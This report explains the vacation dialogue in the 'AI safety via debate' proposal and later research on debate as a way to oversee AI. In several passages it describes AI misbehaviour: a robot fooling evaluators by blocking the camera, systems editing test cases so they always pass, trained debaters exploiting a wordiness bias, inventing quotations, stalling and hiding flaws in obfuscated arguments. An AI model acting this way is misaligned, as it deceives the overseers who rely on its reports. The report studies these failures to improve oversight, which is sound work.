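# The Alaska-versus-Bali vacation example in "AI safety via debate"

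## The vacation dialogue and the training game behind it

Debate is a method for training AI systems in which two agents argue over a question, a judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and the agents learn from winning and losing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way for people to supervise systems that understand more than they do. To show how a debate could help a person who knows less than either agent, they made up an exchange of four short moves. Alice and Bob debate the question "Where should I go on vacation?", and the judge is the person who wants to travel.

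Alice opens with a single word, "Alaska". The judge has no way to grade this recommendation because it doesn't mention any alternatives. Alaska may be a fine choice, but there may be somewhere better.

Bob answers "Bali". If the debate ended here, Bob would win because Bali sounds warmer. The judge may even think the answer is obvious, having forgotten that a trip to Bali requires a passport.

Alice replies, "Bali is out since your passport won't arrive in time." The judge now favors Alaska again, the only destination left, and Alice is ahead. This time the judge has overlooked a faster passport service.

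Bob replies, "Expedited passport service only takes two weeks." Bali is possible again, and it is still warmer. The dialogue breaks off there, and "AI safety via debate" does not describe what the judge might be missing now. One possibility is the departure date, which nobody has mentioned. Two weeks is quick enough only if the trip is more than two weeks away. If the flight left in ten days, Alice could make a good fifth move by pointing out that the passport would still arrive too late.

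So the judge may have felt sure after Bob's first move, and again after Alice's reply, and each time one missing fact was enough to overturn the verdict. (This is why the judge's confidence does not end a debate; the actual stopping rule comes in the next section.)

### Why the judge needs a second agent

Christiano and Amodei had already worked on a simpler way of teaching machines what people want, in which people look at a system's behaviour and reward what they like. It worked well on some tasks. For example, DeepMind (2017) reported that around 900 pieces of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The people giving the feedback only had to recognise a good backflip, not perform or define one.

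Human feedback becomes unreliable when people cannot recognise a good answer. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same line of research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead fooled the evaluators by putting its gripper between the object and the camera. That trick is crude, and a second camera would expose it. A more capable system could give an answer whose flaw its supervisor could not find, however closely they looked. The problem now occurs in practice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that, when asked to solve a programming problem, edit the test cases so that they always pass, which a supervisor who checked only the test results would reward.

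Training a system to point out flaws as well as give answers may not solve the problem, because a person may be no better at judging an objection than at judging the answer. For example, Alice's remark about the passport sounds decisive and raises a real obstacle, but it fails once the judge hears about the expedited service. Bob's rebuttal might have a flaw too. Irving and colleagues saw no natural place to stop this regress before the judge has enough information to decide, so they proposed letting two agents criticise each other until that point.

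In *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Irving described how he came to the idea of debate. He had imagined training one module to explain a system's answers to people, another to explain those explanations, and so on, but for a long time the scheme struck him as "ridiculous epicycles". AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, changed his mind. If each module's job is to find flaws in the previous one's output, the whole stack becomes a two-player contest, and machine learning had just become very good at those.

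Irving's other starting point was amplification, Christiano's related proposal in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, a machine answers them, and those answers are combined to answer the original question. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, later used the same holiday question to explain amplification on the podcast AXRP (2021). Her subquestions included which climates the traveller likes, what flights cost and whether the passport is ready. In basic amplification, someone has to think to ask about the passport. The traveller in the 2018 dialogue didn't think of it, and Alice brought it up because it helped her win. Irving saw this help in finding the considerations that matter as debate's main advantage for the human.

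### The rules

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

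"Alaska" and "Bali" are the answers in step 2, and the two remarks about passports belong to step 3. The dialogue ends before a final verdict.

"AI safety via debate" suggests giving the human judge this instruction: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Truth alone would be too weak a test, since Alice could recite correct facts about Alaskan geology without helping anyone choose a vacation.

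The payoff in step 5 is simple to implement. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it at Google DeepMind to train a language model on mathematics problems. There Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice should win. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25. (The scores add up to one rather than zero, which makes no difference to how the players should play.)

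Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty instead of setting them against each other, but thought this would make things worse. Nobody has an independent test of honesty to base the reward on, so two agents with a shared reward could collude on a story that is consistent but false. In the vacation example, Bob could then leave a bad objection to Bali unanswered and lose nothing, whereas under the zero-sum rule he would lose the game by staying silent.

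The rule does not force either debater to defend a falsehood, because Alice and Bob choose their own answers. Bob could also have answered "Alaska", which would have been sensible if Alaska really were the best destination. In a school debating contest, by contrast, an organiser assigns the sides, so a team may have to argue for something it thinks is wrong.

### Training by self-play, and what the traveller gets

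"AI safety via debate" proposes training Alice and Bob by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself. The same network can play both roles. By 2018, self-play had produced very strong players of Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2. Part of its appeal is that the difficulty adjusts during training. An untrained Alice only has to beat an untrained Bob, and as one improves, the other faces a harder opponent. Using one network for both roles also keeps them roughly equal in strength, which matters because an Alice much stronger than Bob might get away with claims he could not refute.

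People are slow and expensive judges, so the authors expected to train another model to predict human verdicts and let it decide most of the games. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so they did not expect this model to need the debaters' abilities.

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model in both roles in this way, with a weaker model as a fixed judge. When they trained the model without a critic, it soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding Bob kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the best accuracy on held-out problems by about two percentage points. But in early runs Bob learned to exploit the judge's bias towards wordy arguments. His critiques grew longer and longer, and he won almost every game. Limits of up to 150 words per critique stopped this, but also restricted how much Bob could explain.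 The 2018 dialogue doesn't have this problem because Irving and colleagues wrote both parts themselves.

The paper notes that once training is over, the system can stop after step 2, without holding a debate. The traveller asks where to go, and the system gives its opening answer, such as "Bali". The reason to trust this answer is that training has favoured openings that survive attack. If "Bali" regularly lost to an objection about passports, a well-trained agent would have learned to open with something else for a traveller who has no passport.

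The dialogue depicts training, although on a first reading it can look like a customer talking to two rival travel agents. A user of the finished system might never see it. For a holiday, most people would probably take the one-word answer, but there are more cautious ways to use such a system. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that it could play a thousand debates internally before it answers, or that the user could judge a few debates to learn the reasons behind a recommendation. Irving had user-judged debates in mind for questions that the user cares about a great deal.

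### The claim about lying

The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues labelled their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Training rewards the agents only for winning, so it pushes both towards honesty if the claim is true and dishonest openings tend to lose. If the claim is false, the same training produces skilled liars.

The vacation dialogue is a mild example because Alice's objection is partly true. It holds for the ordinary passport service but fails for the fast one, as Bob shows in one sentence. To defend the objection, she would have to make a more specific claim that is easier to check, perhaps that the fast service has closed.

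"AI safety via debate" illustrates debate better with a game in which two players see a photograph and the judge does not. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat and points to a green eye. Bob, who has claimed it shows a dog, must now say the green patch is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the patch. Each lie commits Bob to another, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge. In the paper's informal tests, the honest player usually won.

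"AI safety via debate" calls it an "empirical" question whether the claim holds in any particular setting, and in 2018 the evidence was thin. The paper's one machine experiment used a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games.

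Tests with people and ordinary language came later. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges, and debate made them less accurate in some settings. The human results give the claim some support, though 57.6% accuracy on questions with two options is far from reliable.

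### The same story in OpenAI's blog post

Many readers will have seen the example in OpenAI's blog post of 3 May 2018, which has the same title as the paper, *AI safety via debate*. The four moves are the same, but the wording differs. The post's question is "What's the best place to go on vacation?", which only the top-ranked place can answer, while any good suggestion could answer the paper's "Where should I go". The two questions are closer in meaning than their wording suggests, because the paper later refers to finding the optimal destination. Both versions also refer to "your passport", so even the "best place" has to mean the best place for this traveller.

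The post also makes the reader the judge. Alice "purportedly does research on our behalf", and the passport problem "had not occurred to us", whereas in the paper the judge had only forgotten it. Either way, a debater raises the objection instead of the judge, which is all the example requires. The post leaves out the paper's running score, in which Bob is winning after "Bali" and Alice is winning after the passport objection.

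Neither text says which destination is right. Bob, who argues for Bali, has the last word in both, but both allow for further moves. The first version with a winner is in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), where Irving and his colleague Amanda Askell retold the story with players called Red and Blue. Bali wins there because Irving and Askell decided that Red would have no reply to the expedited service. They also gave an alternative in which Red complains that Bali is too hot and praises Alaska's pleasant summers, and Blue wins by pointing out that it is January.

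Unlike the vacation dialogue, an example Askell used in a 2018 talk includes a reason for its ending. Two agents advise someone on buying a bicycle. Red recommends a road bike, and Blue recommends a cheaper one with a fixed gear. Red points out that the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills, and Blue concedes. The concession makes sense because Askell has told the audience that the buyer cares more about hills than about saving a hundred dollars. In the vacation dialogue, we learn only that the traveller likes warmth and that the passport has not arrived.

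## How the exchange is meant to find the best destination

Irving and colleagues begin with a debate of only two moves. Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge picks between them. Suppose the judge can always tell which of two places is better but has no time to consider every place on Earth. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice wins only by naming the best. The judge needs to make only one comparison because the players search for the best destination themselves.

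In symbols, q is the question, x is Alice's destination, y is Bob's, and H is the judge, who returns 1 when Alice wins. Alice has a winning opening if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a destination x that the judge accepts over every rival y. Alice has to choose first, so Bob can look for a place that beats hers.

### What more moves add

The four-move dialogue has a longer formula of the same kind. Alice has an opening such that, whatever rival destination Bob names, she can raise an objection that makes the judge side with her whatever Bob replies. To show what the extra moves add, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can settle the class of questions called P. If one agent supplies an answer for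 the program to check, it can settle NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. A two-move debate goes one level higher, and each further move adds another level. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

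*AI safety via debate* offers these results as "analogies only". The program in the proof never makes a mistake, whereas the traveller can make mistakes such as forgetting about passports, and nobody expects a trained model to solve every problem in PSPACE. Later theory suggests that the judge's share of the work is even smaller. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for any problem a debate of this kind can decide, the judge needs to inspect only about log n bits of the transcript, where n is the length of the input.

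### Rankings that go in a circle

The two-move argument assumes that the judge's comparisons do not form a cycle. Suppose the traveller prefers Bali to Alaska because it is warmer, Hawaii to Bali because it needs no passport, and Alaska to Hawaii because it is less crowded. Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a cycle. If Alice opens with Alaska, Bob answers Bali. If she opens with Bali, he answers Hawaii, and if she opens with Hawaii, he answers Alaska. Alice loses whichever destination she opens with, so no x satisfies the formula.

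Letting both debaters answer at the same time doesn't help. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses this rule in its mathematical model of debate. Under it, each of the three destinations beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock paper scissors. Each debater's best strategy is then to name each destination a third of the time, so the traveller gets a random recommendation.

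But the judge needs only one destination that beats all the others, not a complete ranking. If the traveller likes Kyoto better than any of these three, Alice can open with Kyoto, and the cycle among the three doesn't affect the result.

Cycles do occur when AI models act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare three chatbots' answers to the same instruction, one pair at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on about 4% to 8% of the instructions, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. Both models are old, and a current one may do better. But GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three chatbots were about equally good, and strong debaters would produce that kind of comparison, since neither would propose a poor destination. The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's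 verdicts over all the instructions, but averaging over many questions is little help to a traveller who has only one.

### The passport chain, worked backwards

A judge with perfectly consistent tastes can still rank two places wrongly because they lack a fact. The traveller would enjoy Bali more than Alaska, but only if they can get there. The debaters' statements about the passport are meant to correct the comparison.

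We can work out who should win by reasoning backwards from the last move. The answer depends on when the traveller leaves. Irving and colleagues give no departure date, so this report adds two possible dates to their example, one three weeks away and the other ten days away. It also assumes that the traveller prefers Bali whenever Bali is possible, and that nothing else prevents the trip.

| Move | Trip in three weeks | Trip in ten days |
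|---|---|---|
| 5. Alice: the flight leaves before the passport comes | False, so not worth making | Stands |
| 4. Bob: expedited service takes two weeks | Stands | Fails |
| 3. Alice: the passport won't arrive in time | Fails | Stands |
| 2. Bob: Bali | Beats Alaska | Loses to Alaska |

With three weeks to go, the passport arrives a week before the flight. Alice has nothing to say at move 5, so Bob's last reply stands and her objection fails. Bali beats Alaska, and Alice should not have opened with Alaska. (She could have foreseen Bob's reply, and whether a capable debater would raise the passport at all is a matter for the next section.)

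With the trip ten days away, the passport would arrive four days late. Alice points this out at move 5, and Bob has no answer. This one added fact reverses every earlier verdict in the chain, so her objection to Bali holds and Alaska wins.

Even so, Alaska may not be the right opening for the ten-day trip. Bob made his mistake at move 2, where he could have said "Hawaii". "AI safety via debate" (2018) mentions that Hawaii is warm and in the United States, so an American traveller could go there without a passport. If warmth is what matters, Alice's winning opening is Hawaii or somewhere better. The two-move argument applies again, now that the judge knows the relevant facts when comparing places.

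### When the debate stops

In the 2018 proposal, a debate ends when one debater resigns after concluding that no further statement would change the judge's mind. Alice resigns after Bob's second statement when the vacation is three weeks long, and Bob resigns after Alice's third when it is ten days long.

The judge's confidence would be a bad signal for when to end the debate. If the debate ended as soon as the traveller felt sure, Bali would win after two moves on both trips, including the one on which the traveller can't get there. If it ended after three moves, Alaska would win on both.

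Kovařík and Carey show how a judge can be repeatedly confident and wrong. In their simplest model, the debaters reveal facts one at a time, and each fact is a zero or a one. If the question is whether the number of ones is odd or even, each revealed one flips the correct answer given the evidence so far. A judge who believes that ones are rare changes their answer each time too, and is confident in it because another one seems so unlikely. Travel snags work in much the same way. Most trips have few, so a traveller who hears about one assumes it was the last.

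The same paper describes how a debater can exploit a limit on the number of statements by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The opponent needs another statement to give the fix, and if the debate reaches the limit first, the problem goes unanswered. Alice's passport objection on the three-week trip is an example. If the debate ended after three moves, she would win with it even though Bob knows the fix.

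Resignation avoids this only if debaters resign when they are beaten. The zero-sum payoff gives them no reason to, because a debater who resigns scores the same as one who keeps arguing and loses. In practice, the debate needs a limit that leaves enough room for the replies that matter. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the last statement still changes that opinion, the debate has not worked. Kovařík and Carey propose checking how much the result depends on who speaks first.

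Stopping a debate early can be safe when the arguments are separate pros and cons, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers. Kovařík and Carey show that if each debater makes the strongest points first, the judge can stop without changing the result once the trailing side could not catch up even by using all its remaining points. The passport chain has no such stopping point because each remark cancels the one before.

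### One line of argument for the whole tree

The dialogue covers only a small part of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. The 2018 paper lists some of the omissions: Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and it is currently February. All the possible arguments and replies form a branching tree. The judge reads only one of the possible dialogues, and there would be 160,000 of them if each of the four moves had just 20 sensible options.

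Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best first move depends on the entire tree of possible games, which no one can search in full. Yet a single game between two strong players is evidence about their opening moves, because each player looked for the moves that would hurt the other most. An amateur who could not evaluate those moves can still count the score at the end and say who is probably the better player. In the same way, if Bob's best attack on Alaska fails, his weaker attacks would presumably have failed too, so the judge doesn't need to hear them.

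Counting prime numbers shows the logic more exactly. Suppose Alice gives the wrong count of primes up to a million. She must then state the count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts has to be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that one number out of the million.

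For this to work, a debater must be able to win by refuting a single point. In school debating, a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered, so both sides try to cover everything. Here Alice could give five reasons for choosing Alaska, and Bob would need to knock down only one. (The authors say that reasons which are each weak but add up to a strong case need more care, and suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each.)

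The result also depends on how good Bob is at finding better destinations. If he has never heard of the best one, Alice can win with the second best. Irving's example of this, in his Future of Life Institute interview, was a debate about whether black swans exist in a world that has exactly one. The debater who claims there are none loses only if the other debater can find that swan.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into a harder version of the problem, which they described in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that the honest debater cannot find, so the judge sees the attack on the argument fail even though the argument is unsound. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes these "obfuscated arguments" as a major obstacle to debate rules that provably lead to the right verdict. It credits a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen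 and colleagues with avoiding them for problems that split into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way. The vacation example does not show this difficulty, because its four short remarks about a passport leave little room to hide a mistake.

### Why Alice may not switch to Hawaii

The 2018 paper considers a different third move, in which Alice says, "Wait, no...Hawaii!" instead of bringing up the passport. Bob should then win, because Alice claimed that Alaska was the best place to go, Bob named somewhere better, and she has in effect agreed with him.

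Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii, even though Hawaii may well be the best of the three destinations. Bob's win shows that Alaska was the wrong opening answer, not that Bali is best. Training needs to teach Alice to open well because the trained system may give the traveller only its opening answer. If she could switch without penalty, she could open with anything and improve on it later. Under the strict rule, she learns to open with Hawaii next time. This seems harsh, since Hawaii would be a helpful suggestion between two friends planning a trip. "AI safety via debate" acknowledges that the rule is unnatural for people who are learning from each other as they talk.

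The rule also keeps the debate short. If a debater could change answers after every refutation, the opponent would have to refute each new answer, and the debate would follow many branches of the tree instead of a single line of argument.

The paper's experiment with handwritten digits provides some early evidence for this. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. In one version, the liar had to name its false digit in advance, a rule called precommitment, and the judge compared only that digit with the true one. In the version without this rule, the judge considered all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong one. The liar could hint at a 3 at first and end up with an 8, much as Alice moves from Alaska to Hawaii.

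| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, no precommitment | Honest side wins, with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment helped because the honest side knew which false digit it was arguing against and could choose its pixels accordingly. The improvement didn't come from narrowing the choice from ten digits to two, because the honest side still had to beat every lie: the researchers let the liar try all nine false digits on each image and counted it as the liar's win if any of them succeeded.

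Precommitment also made the order of play matter less. With six pixels and no precommitment, the honest side won 81.5% of the games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With precommitment, it won 90.4% when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. By Kovařík and Carey's test, this smaller gap is a sign of a healthier debate. However, revealing six pixels of a digit is very different from arguing about a vacation, where the debaters can also lie about the facts.

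### The same question under amplification

Amplification, which works through subquestions, needs more steps than debate to settle the vacation question. Suppose there are 1,000 destinations and a person can compare only two at a time. The natural method is a knockout tournament. The first round leaves 500 places, the second leaves 250, and after ten rounds one remains, because ten doublings make 1,024. A million destinations would take twenty rounds. In general, according to Irving and colleagues, the depth of the amplification tree grows with the logarithm of the number of locations, while a debate needs only two moves if the judge can compare pairs.

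Debate and amplification differ in how much each step can cover. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that a person usually splits a question into two to ten others, whereas a debater can choose from a vast number of possible statements. Bob can therefore go straight to the one destination out of 999 that beats Alice's. He has to know which one it is, so the search happens during his training. The difference disappears if amplification, like debate, trains the part that asks subquestions to expose errors in the answers.

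Irving also thought that amplification would push people towards more abstract questions. A person using it to choose a vacation might start with "What would be a good way to decide where to go on vacation?" and perhaps then ask something even more abstract. A debate can instead start with a specific destination, such as Bali or Alaska.

On AXRP, Barnes went through the holiday question using both debate and amplification. For amplification, she imagined a person giving subquestions about climates, flights and passports to copies of themselves. Since these copies don't exist, one trains a model to imitate them on these small tasks. A second model then learns to imitate a person working with the first model, and so on, until the latest model stands in for a large tree of people answering each other's questions.

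In her debate version, two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's case. One points out that the passport won't be ready. The other replies that expedited service exists and costs less than the more expensive flight to the rival destination. In the 2018 paper, Bob's reply only made Bali possible again. Here the reply adds a remark about cost, which also gives the traveller a reason to prefer that destination. The single exchange covers both passports and prices, which amplification would treat as separate subquestions.

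According to Barnes, one side's win is evidence for its answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms. In her version of the example, as in the original, neither debater asks when the traveller is leaving.

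## Whether capable debaters would argue this way and the judge would end up right

When the trip is three weeks away, Bob can rebut Alice's passport objection with a reply she could have predicted. In a May 2018 discussion of the new paper on the online forum LessWrong, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked why Alice would raise the objection if she knows that Bob has a strong answer. Dai assumed that the example was not meant to be realistic, but thought it could give readers the wrong idea of a typical debate. Dai also asked what the agents would debate if honesty is the winning strategy, since both should then open with the same destination.

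Irving had no account on the forum, so Dai posted his reply for him. Irving was also dissatisfied with how little anyone knew about what near-optimal debates look like, and he called the vacation example "overly simple". He still recommended studying debates of two to four steps, with more realistic counterarguments. He pointed out that once both debaters have given the same true answer, the rest of the debate makes no difference. He thought the important questions were how debaters behave close to such a tie and whether they might settle on a shared answer that is slightly wrong.

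### Why a losing debater would raise the passport

By the third move Alice has committed to Alaska, and the judge prefers Bali. She loses if she resigns or switches to Hawaii, so a weak objection can't hurt her chances. If Bob overlooks the expedited service one time in twenty, raising the passport problem increases her chance of winning from zero to 5%.

Irving and colleagues describe the same behaviour in Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight. This worsens the final score on average, but the fight might succeed, and a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. For the same reason, a losing debater could look for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, or try to mislead the judge.

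"AI safety via debate" suggests a graded score as a remedy. The judge gives Alice any number from −1 to 1, and Bob gets the same number with the opposite sign. Suppose Alice would score −0.2 by admitting that Bali is somewhat better, −0.5 if she raises the passport objection and Bob exposes it, and 0.5 if he misses the answer to it. If Bob has a 5% chance of missing it, raising the objection gives her an average score of 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.45. That is worse than −0.2, so she should concede. However, judging how much better one side did is harder than picking a winner.

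Alice may also be stalling, hoping the debate ends before Bob can reply. Kovařík and Carey model this tactic by multiplying the value of the correct answer by a factor S(p, r), where p is a problem, such as the slow passport, and r is its remedy, such as the expedited service. S is 0 if the problem exists and the remedy doesn't, and 1 otherwise. The judge thinks the remedy is unlikely, so revealing the problem drops the judge's estimate to zero until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal the remedy.

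The tactic can take up more of Bob's turns. He would need ten turns to answer ten such problems, and a single problem could need several remedies, as when a visa requires a form, a photograph and an interview. But stalling fails in this model if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, because an honest debater can then reveal them all, and the judge ends up with the right answer.

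Dai's objection holds for two perfect players with plenty of turns, because Alice then gains nothing by mentioning the passport. It is weaker when Bob can make mistakes or the debate is short, and at least one of these will usually be true in real debates.

Trained models do raise weak objections. In the mathematics debates run by Kenton and colleagues, Bob learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This occasionally won him some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob mostly bluffed against this judge, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Alice's passport remark in the vacation example is milder, since the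 ordinary service really is too slow.

### When both debaters name the same place

A capable Alice would have worked through the passport argument before opening and named Bali or somewhere better. Bob could then do no better than name the same place. The published dialogue therefore shows the kind of mistake that training is supposed to remove. Bob's reply about the expedited service still matters after training, even if he never has to use it, because it makes "Alaska" a bad opening for Alice.

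Agreement between the debaters does not prove that they are right. In Kovařík and Carey's model, answers are numbers, and each debater wants to be closer than the other to the judge's final belief. If Alice answers x, Bob answers y and the judge ends up believing b, Alice's payoff is

|b − y| − |b − x|

When x and y are equal, the payoff is zero whatever the judge believes, so neither debater is penalized for a shared mistake. The chance to win by switching to the truth should lead one of them to abandon the mistake, but only if the debate can convince the judge of the truth.

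A debate can be too short for the judge to reach the right answer. If the question is again whether the number of ones is odd or even, and neither debater has enough turns to reveal every fact, a judge who thinks each hidden fact is equally likely to be a zero or a one will stay at one half. Both debaters then do best by answering "one half", even though the true answer is either zero or one. Similarly, if there were no time to convince the traveller that the passport would arrive, Alice and Bob might both recommend Alaska while knowing that Bali was better.

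Training will not produce perfect play either. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to perfect play would still try to be honest and only miss some arguments, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument". They also wrote that two debaters who are always honest get no practice at exposing lies, so they may forget how, and then one of them can go back to lying and win for a while.

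Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching saved versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and saw no clear sign of any. However, their Bob had no reason to agree with Alice, because he gained whatever share of the votes she lost. Early in training he often conceded that her solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training without a critic.

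The same experiments give more support to the idea that training makes opening answers honest. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because this was the easier way to win. She did so even without an opponent, so Bob's opposition can explain only part of the result.

### Many small reasons

The passport is an unusually convenient consideration, because it can rule out a destination by itself. Most choices of vacation depend on several smaller things, such as prices, crowds and the length of the flight. Kovařík and Carey show how a judge should combine such evidence when the pieces are independent:

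final log-odds = initial log-odds + the sum of the strengths of the arguments

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. Suppose the traveller starts undecided, and Alaska has five independent advantages, each multiplying the odds in favor of Alaska by 1.5. The odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If Bob completely refutes one advantage, the odds are still about 5.1 to 1, or 84%, so the judge should favor Alaska. But Bob would win the debate under the rule that refuting one point is enough.

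If debaters state their confidence in each point, as the 2018 paper suggests, Bob can attack a weak point only when Alice has overstated it. Dai doubted that this would be enough, because an honest Alice with limited time will overstate some points and understate others. Bob can ignore half of her points, study the rest for twice as long, and attack the one she overstated most. Suppose Alice rates all five advantages at 1.5 when one deserves 1.2 and another 1.8. Her errors nearly cancel, and the correct odds are 7.3 to 1, but Bob will tell the judge only about the advantage she overrated. One of Irving's co-authors replied that he was fairly optimistic about fixing this, perhaps by training a model to predict how a debate on each subquestion would turn out.

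Irving and colleagues also propose letting one debater summarise all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary, until they are arguing about a single consideration. Alice would claim odds of 7.6 to 1, and her opponent presumably couldn't overturn that total by finding one advantage worth 1.2. They say this works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general. Reasons for choosing a vacation often interact. For example, Bali's beaches are worth much less to a traveller who arrives in the rainy season.

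*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote, describes a protocol that develops the idea of stated confidence. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives each one a probability. If small changes in these probabilities would change the conclusion much, the protocol gives no answer. A traveller who finds Alaska and Bali almost equally attractive might therefore get none. The plan also covers only technical research questions and leaves out those that involve value judgements, which would exclude most questions about vacations.

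Dai had a related worry that if statements are short and few, debate will favor answers that someone can defend briefly. A destination with one obvious attraction may then beat one with ten modest ones. Irving accepted that there would be a bias, but said one could also describe it as favoring answers that people can be confident of. He left open whether it would produce misleading answers or only less precise ones.

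### A judge who sides with the last speaker

The traveller judging the debate changes sides after every statement, including the last. Irving and colleagues' test requires the judge's opinion to settle before the end, so by that test the debate has failed or is unfinished. But a settled opinion isn't enough to show that a debate worked, because a judge who ignored both debaters would also pass the test.

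The judge could realistically end up wrong, because people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what they already believe. A traveller who is sure that Alaska is always freezing may dismiss anything Alice says about its summers. Both debaters may also rely on a premise that the judge doubts, and because the debate follows only one line of argument, neither may defend it. The 2018 paper suggests possible remedies, including taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges and training people to judge.

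Carro and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. They then chose judges so that about half started with a correct belief about the general topic and half with a false one. One topic was supersonic aircraft, which some judges believed had never existed. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In the consultancy condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions.

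| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People questioning one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people, voting weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 reading a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B reading a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

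The human results are encouraging on belief bias, because debate corrected far more wrong beliefs than it reversed correct ones. Confident judges were also right more often. Across the debate and group conditions, 61.3% of all judgements were correct after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. About a quarter of the confident judgements were still wrong.

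The experiment differs from the vacation example in two relevant ways. Every question had a known answer, which the researchers needed to score the judges. They also assigned the debaters their sides, so one debater always had to defend a false answer and an honest tie was impossible.

Voting improved people's accuracy, as hoped in the 2018 paper, but discussing the debate with other judges did not improve it further. Voting works less well when the judges share a bias. If ten travellers all forgot about passports, for example, their vote would be no more accurate than one traveller's judgement. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which shows that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting systematic errors in judgement and proposes varied juries as a possible defense.

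### Why weaker AI judges gain less

Some AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment showed a form of belief bias, in which debate pushed them further towards what they already believed. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. With a correct belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The model may partly have been following its instructions, which were to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind for good reasons. Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

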